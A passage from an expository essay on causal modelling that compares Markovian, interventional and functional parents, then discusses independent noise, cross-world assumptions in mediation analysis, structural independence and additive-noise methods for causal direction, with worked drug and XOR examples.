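so patients with U₂ = 1 die if they are treated and the others die if they are not. If we put V = 1 − U₂, the second equation becomes Y = X XOR V, so these are the same two models as above with the noise relabelled. Pearl uses them in the book to make his point about counterfactuals, but they also support his later remark, since the causal Bayesian network has no arrow, while the diagram of the second model has one from treatment to death.

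"Rarely" is right in the sense that the coin must be exactly fair. If U = 1 with probability p, then in the XOR model a proportion p of patients recover without the drug and 1 − p recover with it. These are equal only if p = 1/2. More generally, the share of patients the drug helps must exactly equal the share it hurts, which would be an unlikely coincidence in medicine. With p = 0.49 the drug is an interventional parent, although a trial of a thousand patients would usually miss the difference between 49% and 51%.

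Some systems are designed so that a variable is independent of another that it is computed from. In one-time pad encryption, the sender combines each message bit X with a random key bit U and transmits Y = X XOR U. Because of the key, Y is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever the message, so an eavesdropper learns nothing about X from Y. Under the functional definition, X is still a parent of Y, which is the more natural answer because the sender computes Y from X.

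### Why functional parents are unique

A different problem with Markovian parents is that a variable may have more than one set of them. Let A be whether a doctor prescribes a pill, B whether the patient takes it, and C whether the drug shows up in her blood. Suppose patients always follow the doctor's instructions, so B = A, and the blood test is perfect, so C = B. Then only two of the eight combinations of values occur, all 0 and all 1.

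In the order A, B, C, we can choose either A (the prescription) or B (the pill) as the Markovian parent of C (the blood test), because once we know one of them, the other gives no further information about C. Choosing B gives the graph A → B → C, and choosing A gives B ← A → C. If a nurse withholds the pill from a patient who has a prescription, the first graph predicts a negative blood test and the second predicts a positive one. The functional parent of C is B alone, because the function for C copies B and ignores A.

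A function with finitely many inputs has exactly one smallest set of inputs that it needs. *Graph Surgery and the Do-Operator* (Makhija, 2026) proves the main step by changing one input at a time. A function depends on an input if changing that input alone changes the result for some noise value and some setting of the other inputs. Let D be the set of inputs the function depends on. A set of inputs is sufficient if any two settings that agree on the set give the same result under the same noise.

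1. *Every sufficient set contains D.* If an input is in D, there are two settings that differ only in that input and give different results. A set without this input would be the same for both settings, so it could not be sufficient.
2. *D is sufficient.* Take two settings that agree on D. Starting from the first, change one input at a time until we reach the second. Every input that we change is outside D, so the result stays the same at every step.

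D is therefore the unique smallest sufficient set. The proof still works if we ignore a set of noise values with probability zero. Each input outside D may have its own exceptional noise values, but the union of finitely many sets of probability zero also has probability zero. The proof does require a finite number of inputs. For example, a function that equals 1 when an infinite sequence of coin flips contains infinitely many heads depends on the sequence but not on any single flip.

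The second step also requires every intermediate setting to be allowed. To get from A = 0, B = 0 to A = 1, B = 1 by changing one variable at a time, we must pass through a patient who takes the pill without a prescription or one who has a prescription but doesn't take the pill. Neither occurs in the data. If we consider only the combinations that occur, A and B never change alone, so the set D is empty. But the blood test varies, so the empty set is not sufficient, and {A} and {B} are both minimal sufficient sets.

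Pearl notes that Markovian parents are unique for a given order of the variables if every combination of values has positive probability. We can prove this with the same steps by replacing the function's result with the variable's conditional distribution given all the earlier ones. The condition is stronger than necessary. If one patient in a hundred forgets the pill, B becomes the only Markovian parent of C, even though taking the pill without a prescription still has probability zero.

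### A parent with no total effect

A variable can also be a parent of another even when changing it makes no difference to the other. In Makhija's example, B = A and Y = A XOR B. Y is like a lamp that is on when its two switches, A and B, are in different positions. A rod joins the switches, so B always moves with A. Whichever way we set A, Y = A XOR A = 0, and the lamp stays off.

A is still a functional parent of Y. It is also an interventional parent, because the lamp comes on if we hold the downstairs switch, B, at 0 and move the upstairs switch, A. But the lamp is always off in ordinary use, so it is independent of both switches and has no Markovian parents. Unlike the arrow in the coin example, this one can be detected by experiment, as long as the experimenter holds B fixed.

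Makhija uses the example to show the limits of the theorem that an intervention can change an outcome only if it changes the outcome or one of its ancestors. Changing an ancestor does not guarantee that the outcome changes.

The examples compare as follows, if we count only endogenous variables as parents, let X and A be fair coin flips, and take the variables in the order given:

| Model | Markovian parents | Interventional parents | Functional parents |
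|---|---|---|---|
| Y = U | none | none | none |
| Y = X XOR U, with U a fair coin | none | none | X |
| B = A, C = B (parents of C) | A or B | B | B |
| B = A, Y = A XOR B (parents of Y) | none | A and B | A and B |

If the noise terms are independent, the variables are in causal order and every combination of the earlier variables' values occurs, a variable's Markovian and interventional parents are the same, because observing the earlier variables at given values has the same result as setting them to those values. The functional parents may include other variables, but only where their effects on different individuals cancel exactly, as with the coin, or are confined to cases of probability zero, as with the personal dose.

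### Arrows that the functions do not use

Sometimes a function mentions a variable that it does not need. For example, the formula Y = (X and U) or (not X and U) mentions the drug, X, but equals U whatever the value of X. Bongers and colleagues call a model structurally minimal if every function uses only its variable's parents. They prove that every SCM has an equivalent one that is structurally minimal. Two models are equivalent in their sense if they have the same variables and the same noise, and their equations hold for the same values, apart from noise of probability zero. Equivalent models give the same answers to questions about observations, interventions and counterfactuals.

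We can therefore remove an unused input without losing anything. Replacing X XOR U with U, however, changes what would have happened to individual patients, even though the observational and experimental distributions stay the same.

Makhija treats the graph and the functions as separate parts of a model. The graph shows which dependencies are allowed, and the functions determine which ones exist. A model is compatible if every dependency in the functions has an arrow in the graph, and a compatible model is exact if the graph has no other arrows. If the drug has no effect on recovery, a model with an arrow from the drug to recovery is compatible but not exact.

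The distinction helps to clarify a common statement about interventions. Textbooks describe do(X = x) either as deleting the arrows into X or as replacing the function for X with a constant, and often treat the two as equivalent. Makhija points out that they act on different objects. Deleting arrows gives the same graph for do(X = 0) and do(X = 1), while replacing the function also records the value. What we can compare is the dependency graph, which has an arrow from one variable to another exactly when the function for the second depends on the first. The theorem is

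Graph(Fᶥ) = Surg(Graph(F), T)

Here F is the original set of functions, Fᶥ is the set after the intervention, T is the set of variables we intervene on, and Surg deletes every arrow into a variable in T. We get the same graph whether we replace the functions and then draw the dependency graph, or draw the dependency graph and then delete the arrows into T.

The proof checks one possible arrow at a time. If the arrow would point into a variable in T, that variable's function is now constant, so there is no dependency, and Surg has deleted the arrow. If the arrow would point to any other variable, neither operation changes it. The proof checker Lean has verified the theorem. Bongers and colleagues had proved the corresponding result in 2021 for their own definition of a parent, including for models with cycles.

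The match can fail if we start from a graph with unused arrows. In the model where the drug does nothing, for example, the graph still has an arrow from X to Y. If we set X, deleting the arrows into X leaves X → Y in place, while the dependency graph has no arrows. If we set Y, the arrow disappears and the two graphs agree. Makhija shows that they agree for a particular intervention exactly when every unused arrow points into one of the variables we set. They agree for all interventions only if the model is exact. The unused arrows never affect the values the model computes, because the functions alone determine those values.

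Unused arrows make a model less informative. The causal assumptions are in the missing arrows, so each extra arrow removes an assumption and may hide an independence that a researcher could have used. It also at least doubles the number of rows in the child's probability table. But for the trial with no average effect, drawing the arrow is more cautious. A graph with the arrow is compatible with both Y = U and Y = X XOR U, whereas a graph without it rules out the second, in which the drug helps half the patients and hurts the other half.

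### Should every arrow be a dependency?

Some researchers define the parents of a variable as exactly the variables that its function depends on. According to Beckers (2024), in *Nondeterministic Causal Models*, Halpern starts with a function for each variable that takes all the other variables as inputs. X is a parent of Y if, for some setting of the others, changing X changes Y. In 2023 Wysocki extended this definition to models in which a causal law may allow several outcomes for the same inputs. Beckers and Barbero instead include a graph in the model. On their view, every variable that a function depends on must be a parent, but there may also be parents that the function does not depend on.

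The strict definition is useful because the functions determine a single graph, so the two can never conflict. Beckers used this definition in *Equivalent Causal Models* (Beckers, 2020), but he now thinks it is a mistake to enforce it in general, because it does not extend naturally to models with probabilities.

If we leave out the noise and list only the possible outcomes, a patient can recover or fail to recover with or without our drug. Under the strict definition, the drug is therefore not a parent of recovery, even though it raises the probability of recovery from 0.4 to 0.7.

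This is a good objection to defining parents by what is possible. It does not show that we need unused arrows, because we could also use the interventional definition, on which a parent is a variable that can change the probabilities. Beckers's second reason supports the permissive view more directly. He wants to allow X to be a parent even if a failure of faithfulness means that X changes no probabilities. Faithfulness is the assumption that a distribution has no independencies except those that follow from the graph, so it fails when effects happen to cancel.

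The XOR drug is a case of this kind, but if the model includes the noise, the function depends on X, so the strict definition counts X as a parent. The permissive definition is therefore most useful to people who leave the noise out, because the graph may be the only place they can record that the drug acts on patients.

In Beckers's own models, an arrow that makes no difference to any probability still affects counterfactuals. A patient's actual outcome carries over to the imagined world only if the parents of that outcome have the same values there. Suppose recovery has probability 0.5 with and without the drug, and a patient took the drug and recovered. Without it, the patient would certainly have recovered if the graph has no arrow from drug to recovery, but would have had only a 50% chance if it has one. Beckers and Makhija therefore mean different things by such an arrow.

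### Parents depend on which variables we include

Leaving out a variable can give its child new parents, as the sprinkler graph showed. In the pill example, if we leave out B, the prescription becomes the parent of the blood test. Adding a variable for whether the pill dissolved would remove the arrow from B to C.

Beckers compares the model E = C with the model D = C and E = D, and argues that they should count as equivalent for anyone interested only in C and E. He considers the number of arrows between two variables inessential, since a modeller can presumably always find another intermediate step. He therefore focuses on ancestors rather than parents.

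Even ancestry takes some care to define. In one of Beckers's examples, the first model is E = 2C, where C is 0 or 1, and the second is A = C, B = C and E = A + B. In both, changing C from 0 to 1 changes E from 0 to 2. But in the second model, neither the route through A nor the route through B produces this change alone, because each adds only 1. Beckers therefore follows sets of variables that change together.

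Leaving out a variable can also remove an ancestor, as the lamp example shows. If we drop the downstairs switch from the model, the lamp's function becomes A XOR A, which is always 0, so the upstairs switch is no longer a parent or an ancestor of the lamp. Someone who knew only about the upstairs switch and the lamp would conclude that the two are unconnected, and would be right as long as the rod stays in place.

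A variable's interventional parents can change when we turn noise into an ordinary variable. Suppose we discover what U is in the XOR model, perhaps a gene, and can hold it fixed. Changing X then flips Y, so the drug, which was already a functional parent of recovery, becomes an interventional parent too. The receiver of an encrypted message is in a similar position because they know the key.

### Variables that matter only sometimes

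A door opens if someone uses a valid card and enters the correct code, or if a person inside presses a button. Beckers uses a function of this form, Y = (A and B) or C. The card A matters only if the code B is correct and nobody presses the button C. The button matters only if the card and the code are not both valid. All three variables are functional parents of Y, because a variable needs to make a difference in only one setting of the others.

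The interventional definition therefore needs the words "for some setting k". Giudice and colleagues instead write "for every k". Taken literally, this would leave the door with no parents, since each of its three inputs makes no difference in some settings. They presumably intend the weaker condition, because a network without these arrows could not represent how the door works.

Similarly, a drug that affects one person in a million is a functional parent of recovery and has the same arrow as a drug that cures everyone. The graph also does not show when a parent matters. If someone presses the button, the card and the code give no further information about the door, but both still have arrows to it.

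Heymann, De Lara and Chancelier (2021), in *Causal Inference Theory with Information Dependency Models*, call such arrows "spurious". They propose a more detailed description, which specifies what information each function may use in each situation instead of listing its parents. For the door, we could specify that the function always uses C, but uses A and B only if C = 0. They took the idea from work by Witsenhausen in the 1970s. When a function always uses the same inputs, their method gives the usual answer, the smallest set of variables the function needs.

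### Holding everything else fixed can mislead

The interventional definition has one more weakness. *Axioms of causal relevance* (Galles and Pearl, 1997) describes a hypothetical experiment on rats in which temperature has no effect on a rat's activity when its diet is held constant, and no effect on its choice of diet when its activity is held constant. These findings do not rule out an effect of temperature on activity when diet is free to vary.

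If "no effect" means no change in probabilities, this conclusion does not follow. Let T be 1 if the cage is warm, D be 1 if the rat chooses the rich diet, and R be 1 if it is active. Suppose that a hidden trait U, which half of all rats have, influences both diet and activity:

D = T XOR U

R = D XOR U

If we hold the diet fixed, half the rats are active at either temperature. If we hold activity fixed, half choose the rich diet at either temperature. Changing the diet at a fixed temperature does not alter the proportion of active rats either, so none of the three variables is an interventional parent of another. But if we set only the temperature and let diet and activity respond, R = T XOR U XOR U = T, so every rat in a warm cage is active and every rat in a cold cage is inactive.

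Galles and Pearl call the probabilistic definition of causal irrelevance "inferentially very weak". It supports more conclusions if we also assume stability, meaning that changing the individual processes in a system never destroys an irrelevance. The rat example violates this assumption. If 60% of the rats had the trait instead of half, temperature would affect their choice of diet even while we held their activity fixed.

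If temperature were not a functional parent of diet or activity, it could not affect either of them. In this model, temperature is a parent of diet, and diet is a parent of activity, so the graph shows that temperature affects activity through diet.

The interventional graph fails here only because the same U appears in both functions. If diet and activity had separate, independent noise terms, each variable's distribution, with all the others held fixed, would depend only on its interventional parents. The truncated factorisation would then give the right answer for every intervention, even if the graph left out some functional parents.

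## What it means to assume that the noise terms are independent

The rat example caused trouble because one hidden trait entered two functions. Most of the earlier results, including the match between a structural causal model (SCM) and its Bayesian network, excluded this by assuming that each variable has its own noise term and that these terms are independent. Roughly, this means that the modeller has not left out a common cause of two variables in the model. Such a cause would be part of both variables' noise terms, which would then normally be dependent.

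Two lamps wired to one hidden switch show what goes wrong. Let U be a fair coin that sets the switch:

X = U

Y = U

The lamps are always on or off together, so P(Y = 1 | X = 1) = 1. But if we run the first lamp from a battery, the switch still controls the second, so P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) = 1/2. No causal Bayesian network on X and Y alone correctly describes both the correlation between the lamps and the effect of intervening on each one. With no arrow, the network wrongly makes the lamps independent. With X → Y, it wrongly predicts that lighting the first lamp always lights the second. With Y → X, it wrongly predicts that lighting the second always lights the first.

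Noise terms can also be more weakly dependent. *A Hierarchy of Graphical Models for Counterfactual Inferences* (Yang and Bareinboim, 2025) gives an example in which X is 1 for 40% of people, and Y is 1 if X or the noise U_Y is 1. U_Y is 1 for 70% of the people with X = 1 and for 30% of the others. Among people with X = 0, 30% therefore have Y = 1. If we set X to 0 for everyone, the share with Y = 1 is 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.3, or 46%.

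### Drawing shared noise

One remedy for dependent noise is to draw a two-headed arrow, X ↔ Y, between any two variables whose functions share an exogenous variable or whose noise terms are correlated. Researchers call models with such arrows semi-Markovian. In these models a variable may depend on more than its parents, so the factorisation must also condition on the earlier variables that two-headed arrows connect to it, and on those variables' parents.

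The other remedy is to make the shared part its own exogenous variable, as the definition by Bongers and colleagues requires. The lamps then share a single exogenous variable, U, with an arrow to each lamp. If we know what the shared factor is and can measure it, we can make it endogenous, as we did with severity.

Shared noise does not always prevent us from finding the effect of an intervention. Suppose that a drug works only by reducing inflammation, and that an unrecorded trait makes some patients both keener to take the drug and less likely to recover. Let M = 1 if the inflammation subsides. The graph is X → M → Y with a two-headed arrow between X and Y. Half the patients take the drug. The inflammation subsides in 80% of them and in 20% of the others, and the recovery rates are:

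| | Inflammation subsided | Inflammation did not subside |
|---|---|---|
| Took the drug | 60% | 20% |
| Did not take it | 80% | 40% |

Overall, 52% of those who took the drug recover, against 48% of those who did not. To find the drug's real effect, we work in two stages. Nothing hidden links the drug to inflammation, so the 80% and 20% also hold if we assign the drug ourselves. The hidden trait links inflammation to recovery only through the choice of drug, so we can average over that choice. Recovery would be 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.7 if everyone's inflammation subsided and 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.3 if nobody's did. Putting the stages together gives

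P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)) = 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.62

P(Y = 1 | do(X = 0)) = 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.38

The drug adds 24 points, not 4. Yang and Bareinboim derive this "front-door" formula in two ways, first with the hidden trait as an explicit variable that cancels at the end, and then with a two-headed arrow in place of the trait, so that it never appears in the algebra. The method would fail if the drug also affected recovery directly.

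### Independence between two worlds

So far, independent noise has been a claim about omitted causes, and a trial could show it to be false. When a cause has two routes to its effect, the assumption also has consequences that an ordinary trial cannot check.

Suppose we randomise a different drug, which acts on recovery both by reducing inflammation and in some other way. The graph has arrows X → M, M → Y and X → Y, and the trial gives these results:

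| | Inflammation subsides | Recover if it subsides | Recover if it does not | Recover overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drug | 75% | 80% | 40% | 70% |
| No drug | 50% | 60% | 20% | 40% |

Let M(0) be whether a patient's inflammation would subside without the drug, and Y(1, m) whether she would recover if we gave her the drug and set her inflammation to m. In the SCM, M(0) is a function of U_M alone and Y(1, m) is a function of U_Y alone, so if U_M and U_Y are independent, M(0) and Y(1, m) are too. But we can't observe both in the same patient, because we see M(0) only if she goes without the drug and Y(1, m) only if she takes it. Statisticians call this kind of independence cross-world, and the University of Oxford course notes describe such claims as untestable by any experiment, even in principle.

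There are surprisingly many such claims. Wang and colleagues count them for a model with three binary variables and the same arrows as the severity example. Seven yes-or-no facts describe a patient: her severity, the treatment she would choose at each level of severity, and her outcome under each of the four combinations of severity and treatment. Their joint distribution takes 127 numbers to specify. We can find the drug's average effect by assuming only that, among equally severe cases, the choice of treatment is independent of the outcome with the drug and, separately, of the outcome without it. This leaves 123 numbers. Independent noise leaves only 19: 1 for severity, 3 for the response types of treatment and 15 for those of recovery.

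The other 104 restrictions do not help identify the average effect. One of them is that whether a patient would take the drug if her case were severe is independent of whether she would recover if it were mild. Wang and colleagues observe that statisticians often consider independent errors a mild assumption because it resembles the one they make in ordinary regression. Many of the same people consider "no unmeasured confounding" extremely strong, although it is the weaker assumption.

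Some questions do need the extra restrictions. How much of the drug's 30-point effect would remain if it did not change anyone's inflammation? The natural direct effect answers this by comparing two situations for each patient. In the first she takes the drug, but her inflammation is whatever it would have been without it. In the second she simply goes without. We need the average of Y(1, M(0)), which we can write as

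P(Y(1, M(0)) = 1) = Σ P(M(0) = m) × P(Y(1, m) = 1 | M(0) = m)

= Σ P(M(0) = m) × P(Y(1, m) = 1)

= Σ P(M = m | X = 0) × P(Y = 1 | X = 1, M = m)

where the sums run over the two values of m. The second line uses the cross-world independence, and the third uses the trial and the absence of hidden causes. The result is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.6. The natural direct effect is therefore 0.6 − 0.4, or 20 of the 30 points, and the remaining 10 come from reduced inflammation. Pearl published this "mediation formula" in 2001.

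### The single-world model

James Robins proposed a weaker model in 1986, the "finest fully randomized causally interpretable structured tree graph" (FFRCISTG), which he and Thomas Richardson later developed further. Suppose we choose one value for every variable in the graph and ask what each variable would be if its parents had the chosen values. The model assumes that the answers are independent of one another, for every choice of values. In our drug example, the model therefore takes X, M(0) and Y(0, m) to be independent, and likewise X, M(1) and Y(1, m). It does not assume that M(0) and Y(1, m) are independent, because they require different values of X. *On the Causal Interpretation of Randomized Interventional Indirect Effects* (2022) defines both models and points out that Pearl's assumptions imply those of Robins.

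Richardson and Robins draw these assumptions as a single-world intervention graph. To withhold the drug in the severity example, we split the node X into the patient's own choice, which keeps the arrow from severity, and the value 0 that we impose, which keeps the arrow to recovery. We relabel recovery Y(0). The only path between the patient's own choice and Y(0) now passes through severity, so the two are independent given severity.

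The single-world assumption is enough to answer some questions about what would have happened. For example, we needed a trial as well as the records to find that 28% of the patients who chose the drug would have recovered without it. With this assumption, the records alone are enough if they include severity. Shpitser and Tchetgen Tchetgen (2016), in *Causal inference with a graphical hierarchy of interventions*, sort a large class of questions into those that can be answered with Robins's model and those, such as mediation, that need Pearl's.

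Robins and Richardson give an example that satisfies their model but not Pearl's. In medical terms, let X be a drug, M whether inflammation subsides, Y whether the patient recovers, and G a gene that half of all patients have. Without the drug, inflammation subsides in exactly the patients with the gene, and nobody recovers. With the drug, inflammation never subsides, and exactly the patients with the gene recover. M and Y are independent under either treatment, because one of them is the same for everybody. But M(0) and Y(1, m) both equal G, so they are dependent, which Pearl's model does not allow. If they were instead equal to two unrelated genes, each carried by half of all patients, every experiment on X, M and Y would give the same distribution of results.

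For our trial, the weaker model gives only a range for the natural direct effect. The share of patients with Y(1, M(0)) = 1 has two parts:

- Patients with M(0) = 1 and Y(1, 1) = 1. These two facts hold for 50% and 80% of patients, so they overlap in at least 30% and at most 50%.
- Patients with M(0) = 0 and Y(1, 0) = 1. These hold for 50% and 40%, so they overlap in at least 0% and at most 40%.

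The total lies between 30% and 90%, and the natural direct effect between −10 and +50 points. These are the sharp bounds that *An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis* (2020) takes from earlier work by Robins and Richardson. Pearl's model gives a natural direct effect of exactly 20 points, which in this example is the middle of the range.

### The argument over independent errors

Defenders of Pearl's model have argued that it is hard to think of a realistic process that satisfies the weaker model but not the stronger one. The gene example helps to explain why, because the gene has to stop affecting recovery in exactly the situation where it affects inflammation, and vice versa. If it affected both in the same situation, it would be an ordinary hidden common cause, and both models would fail. Yang and Bareinboim formalize this argument by proving that if the noise terms are related,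 the single-world independencies can hold only through exact cancellations, which have measure zero among all the models with these independencies.

*An Interventionist Approach to Mediation Analysis* responds with a process that includes one more variable and a deterministic step. In this process the single-world assumptions hold, but the cross-world independence fails for almost all distributions. An appeal to "almost all" can therefore support either side, depending on which set of models we start with. I think it is more useful to ask pharmacologists whether a particular drug could work like the one in the gene example.

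Robins and Richardson also object on principle. *Multivariate Counterfactual Systems And Causal Graphical Models* (2020) calls their model "ontologically liberal, but epistemologically conservative". The model lets us define every counterfactual that an SCM does, but it gives exact answers only when experiments on the variables could in principle confirm them. Wang and colleagues, who include Robins and Richardson, add that untestable assumptions weaken the link between causal inference and experiment.

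Pearl's usual argument for his model is that listing things that might affect both inflammation and recovery is easier than judging whether M(0) is independent of Y(1, m). Even Wang and colleagues recommend SCMs for judging whether such statements are plausible. But the list has to be made carefully. *Insights into the "cross-world" independence assumption of causal mediation analysis* (2020) discusses intermediate confounders, which are affected by the drug and then influence both inflammation and recovery. Sleep might be one. A patient's sleep with the drug is usually related to her sleep without it, so M(0) and Y(1, m) are related too, even if all the noise terms are independent. The paper's main point is that the cross-world assumption can fail in other ways as well.

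Yang and Bareinboim also criticise the weaker model's graphs for not marking correlated noise. In their example with the 70% and 30%, the graph X → Y would imply that X is independent of what Y would be if X were 0, which is false. But they reconstructed the rule that produces this graph themselves, since they found no formal one in Robins and Richardson's work. Robins and Richardson could answer that the graph should include the hidden common cause.

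More importantly, they ask what counts as an experiment. Suppose the drug has two ingredients, one that acts on inflammation and one that acts on recovery directly. If we give patients only the second, their inflammation is M(0) and their outcome is Y(1, M(0)). A recovery rate of 60% would agree with Pearl's assumption, and any other rate would refute it. Yang and Bareinboim call this counterfactual randomisation. It may be impossible for a drug with a single ingredient, so the Oxford notes are right about many real cases but too strong as a general statement.

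### Reading the same graph at different strengths

This work led Yang and Bareinboim to distinguish five ways of reading a graph. Consider a diet that affects body mass index (BMI) and cholesterol by separate routes. The graph has an arrow from diet to each of the other two and nothing else. Each row of the table adds to the ones above it:

| How we read the graph | What it implies | What could refute it |
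|---|---|---|
| Bayesian network | Among people on the same diet, BMI and cholesterol are independent | Observation |
| Causal Bayesian network | Assigning a diet has the same results as observing people on it, and changing BMI does not change cholesterol | Randomised trials |
| Level 2.25 | The diet a person would choose, and her BMI and cholesterol on any one assigned diet, are all independent | Trials that record each person's own choice before assigning a diet |
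| Level 2.5 | Her BMI on one diet is independent of her cholesterol on another | Trials in which BMI responds to one diet and cholesterol to another |
| Counterfactual Bayesian network | All the BMIs she would have on different diets, taken together, are independent of all the cholesterol levels and of her own choice | No known experiment |

A counterfactual Bayesian network must meet three conditions. First, variables without shared noise must be independent in the strong sense of the last row. Second, once we have set a variable's parents, setting any other variable must not affect it, whatever else is true of the person. Third, setting a parent to the value it already has must change nothing. Every SCM satisfies these conditions for its own graph, which has two-headed arrows between variables that share noise.

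Even the graph X → Y implies more under each successive reading. As a Bayesian network, it does not restrict the joint distribution of X and Y. As a causal Bayesian network, it implies that Y has the same distribution whether X is set to a value or observed to have that value, and that setting Y does not change X. As a counterfactual Bayesian network, it also implies that X is independent of the *pair* of outcomes that a person would have with X = 0 and with X = 1.

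The independencies in Robins's model match level 2.25 if the graph contains no hidden variables. The natural direct effect requires level 2.5, so Robins's model is slightly too weak for it and Pearl's is stronger than necessary. Yang and Bareinboim recommend using the weakest reading that is enough to answer the question. This seems sensible, but someone who has already written down an SCM with independent noise has made the assumptions in the last row.

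*Formulating Cross-World Mediation Estimands Through Single-World Mixtures* (2026) represents the same disagreement differently, drawing M(0), M(1) and the various Y(x, m) as separate nodes. Robins's model has two-headed arrows between nodes that belong to different treatments, and Pearl's has none.

### Independencies that follow from the functions

If the noise terms are independent, we can work out which nodes of the graph must be independent too by using moralisation or an equivalent test called d-separation. Both tests find exactly the independencies that hold in *every* distribution satisfying the Markov condition. They use only the arrows, so they may miss independencies that follow from the functions.

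In the pill example, the prescription A determines whether the patient takes the pill, B, which determines the blood test, C. The graph A → B → C does not imply that B and C are independent given A. But once we know the prescription, neither can vary, so they are independent given A. *Factored space models* (Garrabrant, 2024) points out that when some variables are fixed functions of others, generally no graph implies exactly the independencies that hold.

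His alternative is structural independence, which is independence that holds for every distribution of the noise in which the noise terms are independent of one another, with the functions kept fixed. A variable's history is the smallest set of noise terms that determines its value. The theorem is that two variables are structurally independent exactly when their histories have no noise term in common.

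If U is a fair coin, X and Y are independent in both the model Y = U and the model Y = X XOR U. In the first, the history of X is {U_X} and that of Y is {U}. These do not overlap, so the independence is structural. In the second, the history of Y is {U_X, U}, which overlaps with that of X, so the independence is a coincidence.

One half of the theorem is easy to check. If X and Y use different noise terms and the terms are independent, then X and Y are independent. For the other half, we can follow the proof in Mayer (2025), in *A Theory of Structural Independence*. Suppose that X and Y are independent under every distribution of the noise. Take two such distributions, P and Q, that differ only in the probabilities of one noise term, U₁. Their average, half P and half Q, also differs from them only in U₁, so X and Y must be independent under the average too. If we write this out for an event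 A about X and an event B about Y, most of the terms cancel, leaving

[P(A) − Q(A)] × [P(B) − Q(B)] = 0

A change to the distribution of U₁ therefore cannot alter the probabilities of both A and B. If U₁ is in the history of X, almost every such change alters the probability of some event A, so it cannot alter the probability of any event B. Since probabilities vary smoothly with the distribution of U₁, the remaining changes cannot alter the probability of any B either. So U₁ is not in the history of Y, and the histories do not overlap.

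When we condition on a third variable, the definition of a history needs a second requirement. Any values that the noise terms in the history can still take must be possible together with any values that the other terms can still take. Suppose we flip two coins and learn only that they match. Each coin's value still depends only on its own flip, but knowing one coin now tells us the other. A single flip fails the second requirement, because heads on one coin rules out tails on the other, so the history of each coin given the match is both flips. With this change, the theorem also holds for conditional independence. Garrabrant's version generalises the theorem behind d-separation, and Mayer extends the result to continuous variables and to infinitely many noise terms.

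Structural independence also applies to quantities that are not nodes in the graph, such as sums. Mayer uses this to infer the direction of causation. Suppose a household's rent gives no information about its total spending, and this is not a coincidence. Then the histories of rent and total spending do not overlap. Rent equals total spending minus other spending, so every noise term in the history of rent must be in the history of one of these two, and therefore in that of other spending. If each variable also has noise of its own that matters, rent must be an ancestor of other spending, which fits a family that cuts back elsewhere when the rent is high. Mayer calls this a toy setting. The conclusion may not hold if the independence is a coincidence, but he proves that such coincidences are rare in a topological sense, as they were for faithfulness.

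### When data can refute independent noise

With two variables and unrestricted functions, independent noise has no consequences for observational data. The recipe that turns a probability table into a function works for X → Y and for Y → X, whatever the data. The situation changes if we limit the functions. Suppose that

Y = f(X) + N

where N is noise independent of X. If we know f, we can calculate the noise as Y − f(X), and then check whether it is independent of X.

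Let X and N each be 1 or −1 with equal probability, and let Y = X + N. Here is what an observer would see:

| Y | Probability | X |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1/4 | always 1 |
| 0 | 1/2 | 1 or −1, equally often |
| −2 | 1/4 | always −1 |

No additive model fits with Y as the cause. Such a model would be X = g(Y) + N′, with N′ independent of Y, so X would vary by the same amount at every value of Y. But X varies when Y is 0 and does not vary when Y is 2 or −2, and no choice of g can change this. An additive model with X as the cause does fit, because Y varies equally at both values of X.

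Without the restriction to additive noise, a model from Y to X is easy to find. Let N′ be a fair coin with values 1 and −1, independent of Y, and let X = Y/2 when Y is 2 or −2 and X = N′ when Y is 0. This model reproduces the table exactly. The conclusion about direction therefore depends on the additive form, and someone who doubts that form has no reason to accept the conclusion.

The method also fails for the normal distribution, the one that statisticians use most. Suppose that X and N are independent and both follow the standard normal distribution. We can always write

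X = Y/2 + (X − N)/2

The last term is uncorrelated with Y = X + N. If the variables are jointly normal, the two are therefore independent, and an additive model fits in both directions. In the example with 1 and −1, they are also uncorrelated but not independent, and this dependence shows which direction is causal.

In 2006 Shimizu and co-authors developed this idea into a general method called the linear non-Gaussian acyclic model, or LiNGAM. If every function is linear and none of the noise is normal, the distribution of the data determines the whole graph. In 2008 Hoyer and co-authors showed that non-linear functions usually make it possible to identify the direction too, because a model with additive noise fits in only one direction except in rare cases. If the noise is normal, such a model can fit in both directions only when the function is linear. Later work covers models that apply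 a further function to the sum of function and noise.

Wang and colleagues reviewed these methods in 2025 and are cautious about them. The graph of a linear model with normal noise is identifiable if all the noise terms have the same variance, but changing the units of one variable can break this condition. They are more concerned that an additive model can fail when an intermediate variable is left out. In our example, let Z equal Y when Y is positive and 0 otherwise, plus some independent noise. The effects of X on Y and of Y on Z are both additive, but the effect of X on Z is not additive if Y is unmeasured. When X = −1, Y is never positive, so only the noise in Z varies. When X = 1, Y is 0 or 2, so Z varies more. A researcher with data only on X and Z would reject the additive model from X to Z, even though X does cause Z. Since there are nearly always unmeasured steps between a cause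 and its effect, Wang and colleagues suggest treating additive models as approximations.

Additive models can also reveal shared noise. Let X = U + N₁ and Y = U + N₂, where U, N₁ and N₂ are independent and each equal to 1 or −1. When X is 2, U must be 1, so Y is 0 or 2. When X is 0, Y can be −2, 0 or 2. The spread of Y changes with X, and by symmetry the spread of X changes with Y, so an additive model fits in neither direction. We might then suspect a hidden common cause, although non-additive functions could produce the same result. This test doesn't reveal the switch behind the two lamps, because the noiseless additive models Y = X and X = Y both fit.

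## Whether the noise must stand for something real

The hidden switch behind the two lamps is a physical object that an electrician could find by following the wires. It is harder to say what the noise term U in the drug model refers to. So far we have treated U as a number that a patient keeps whether or not she takes the drug, and used it to work out what would have happened to her. The answer is about her if U stands for facts about her, but if U is only a device for turning a probability table into a function, the answer may reflect only the function we chose.

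In their paper on the probability of necessity, Tian and Pearl take the exogenous variables U to be real. They describe them as details that the researchers did not record, such as each person's physiology and medical history, their "mental and spiritual attitude", and when and how the exposure took place. In their view these details determine the outcome, which fits the Laplacean picture of nature that Pearl prefers.

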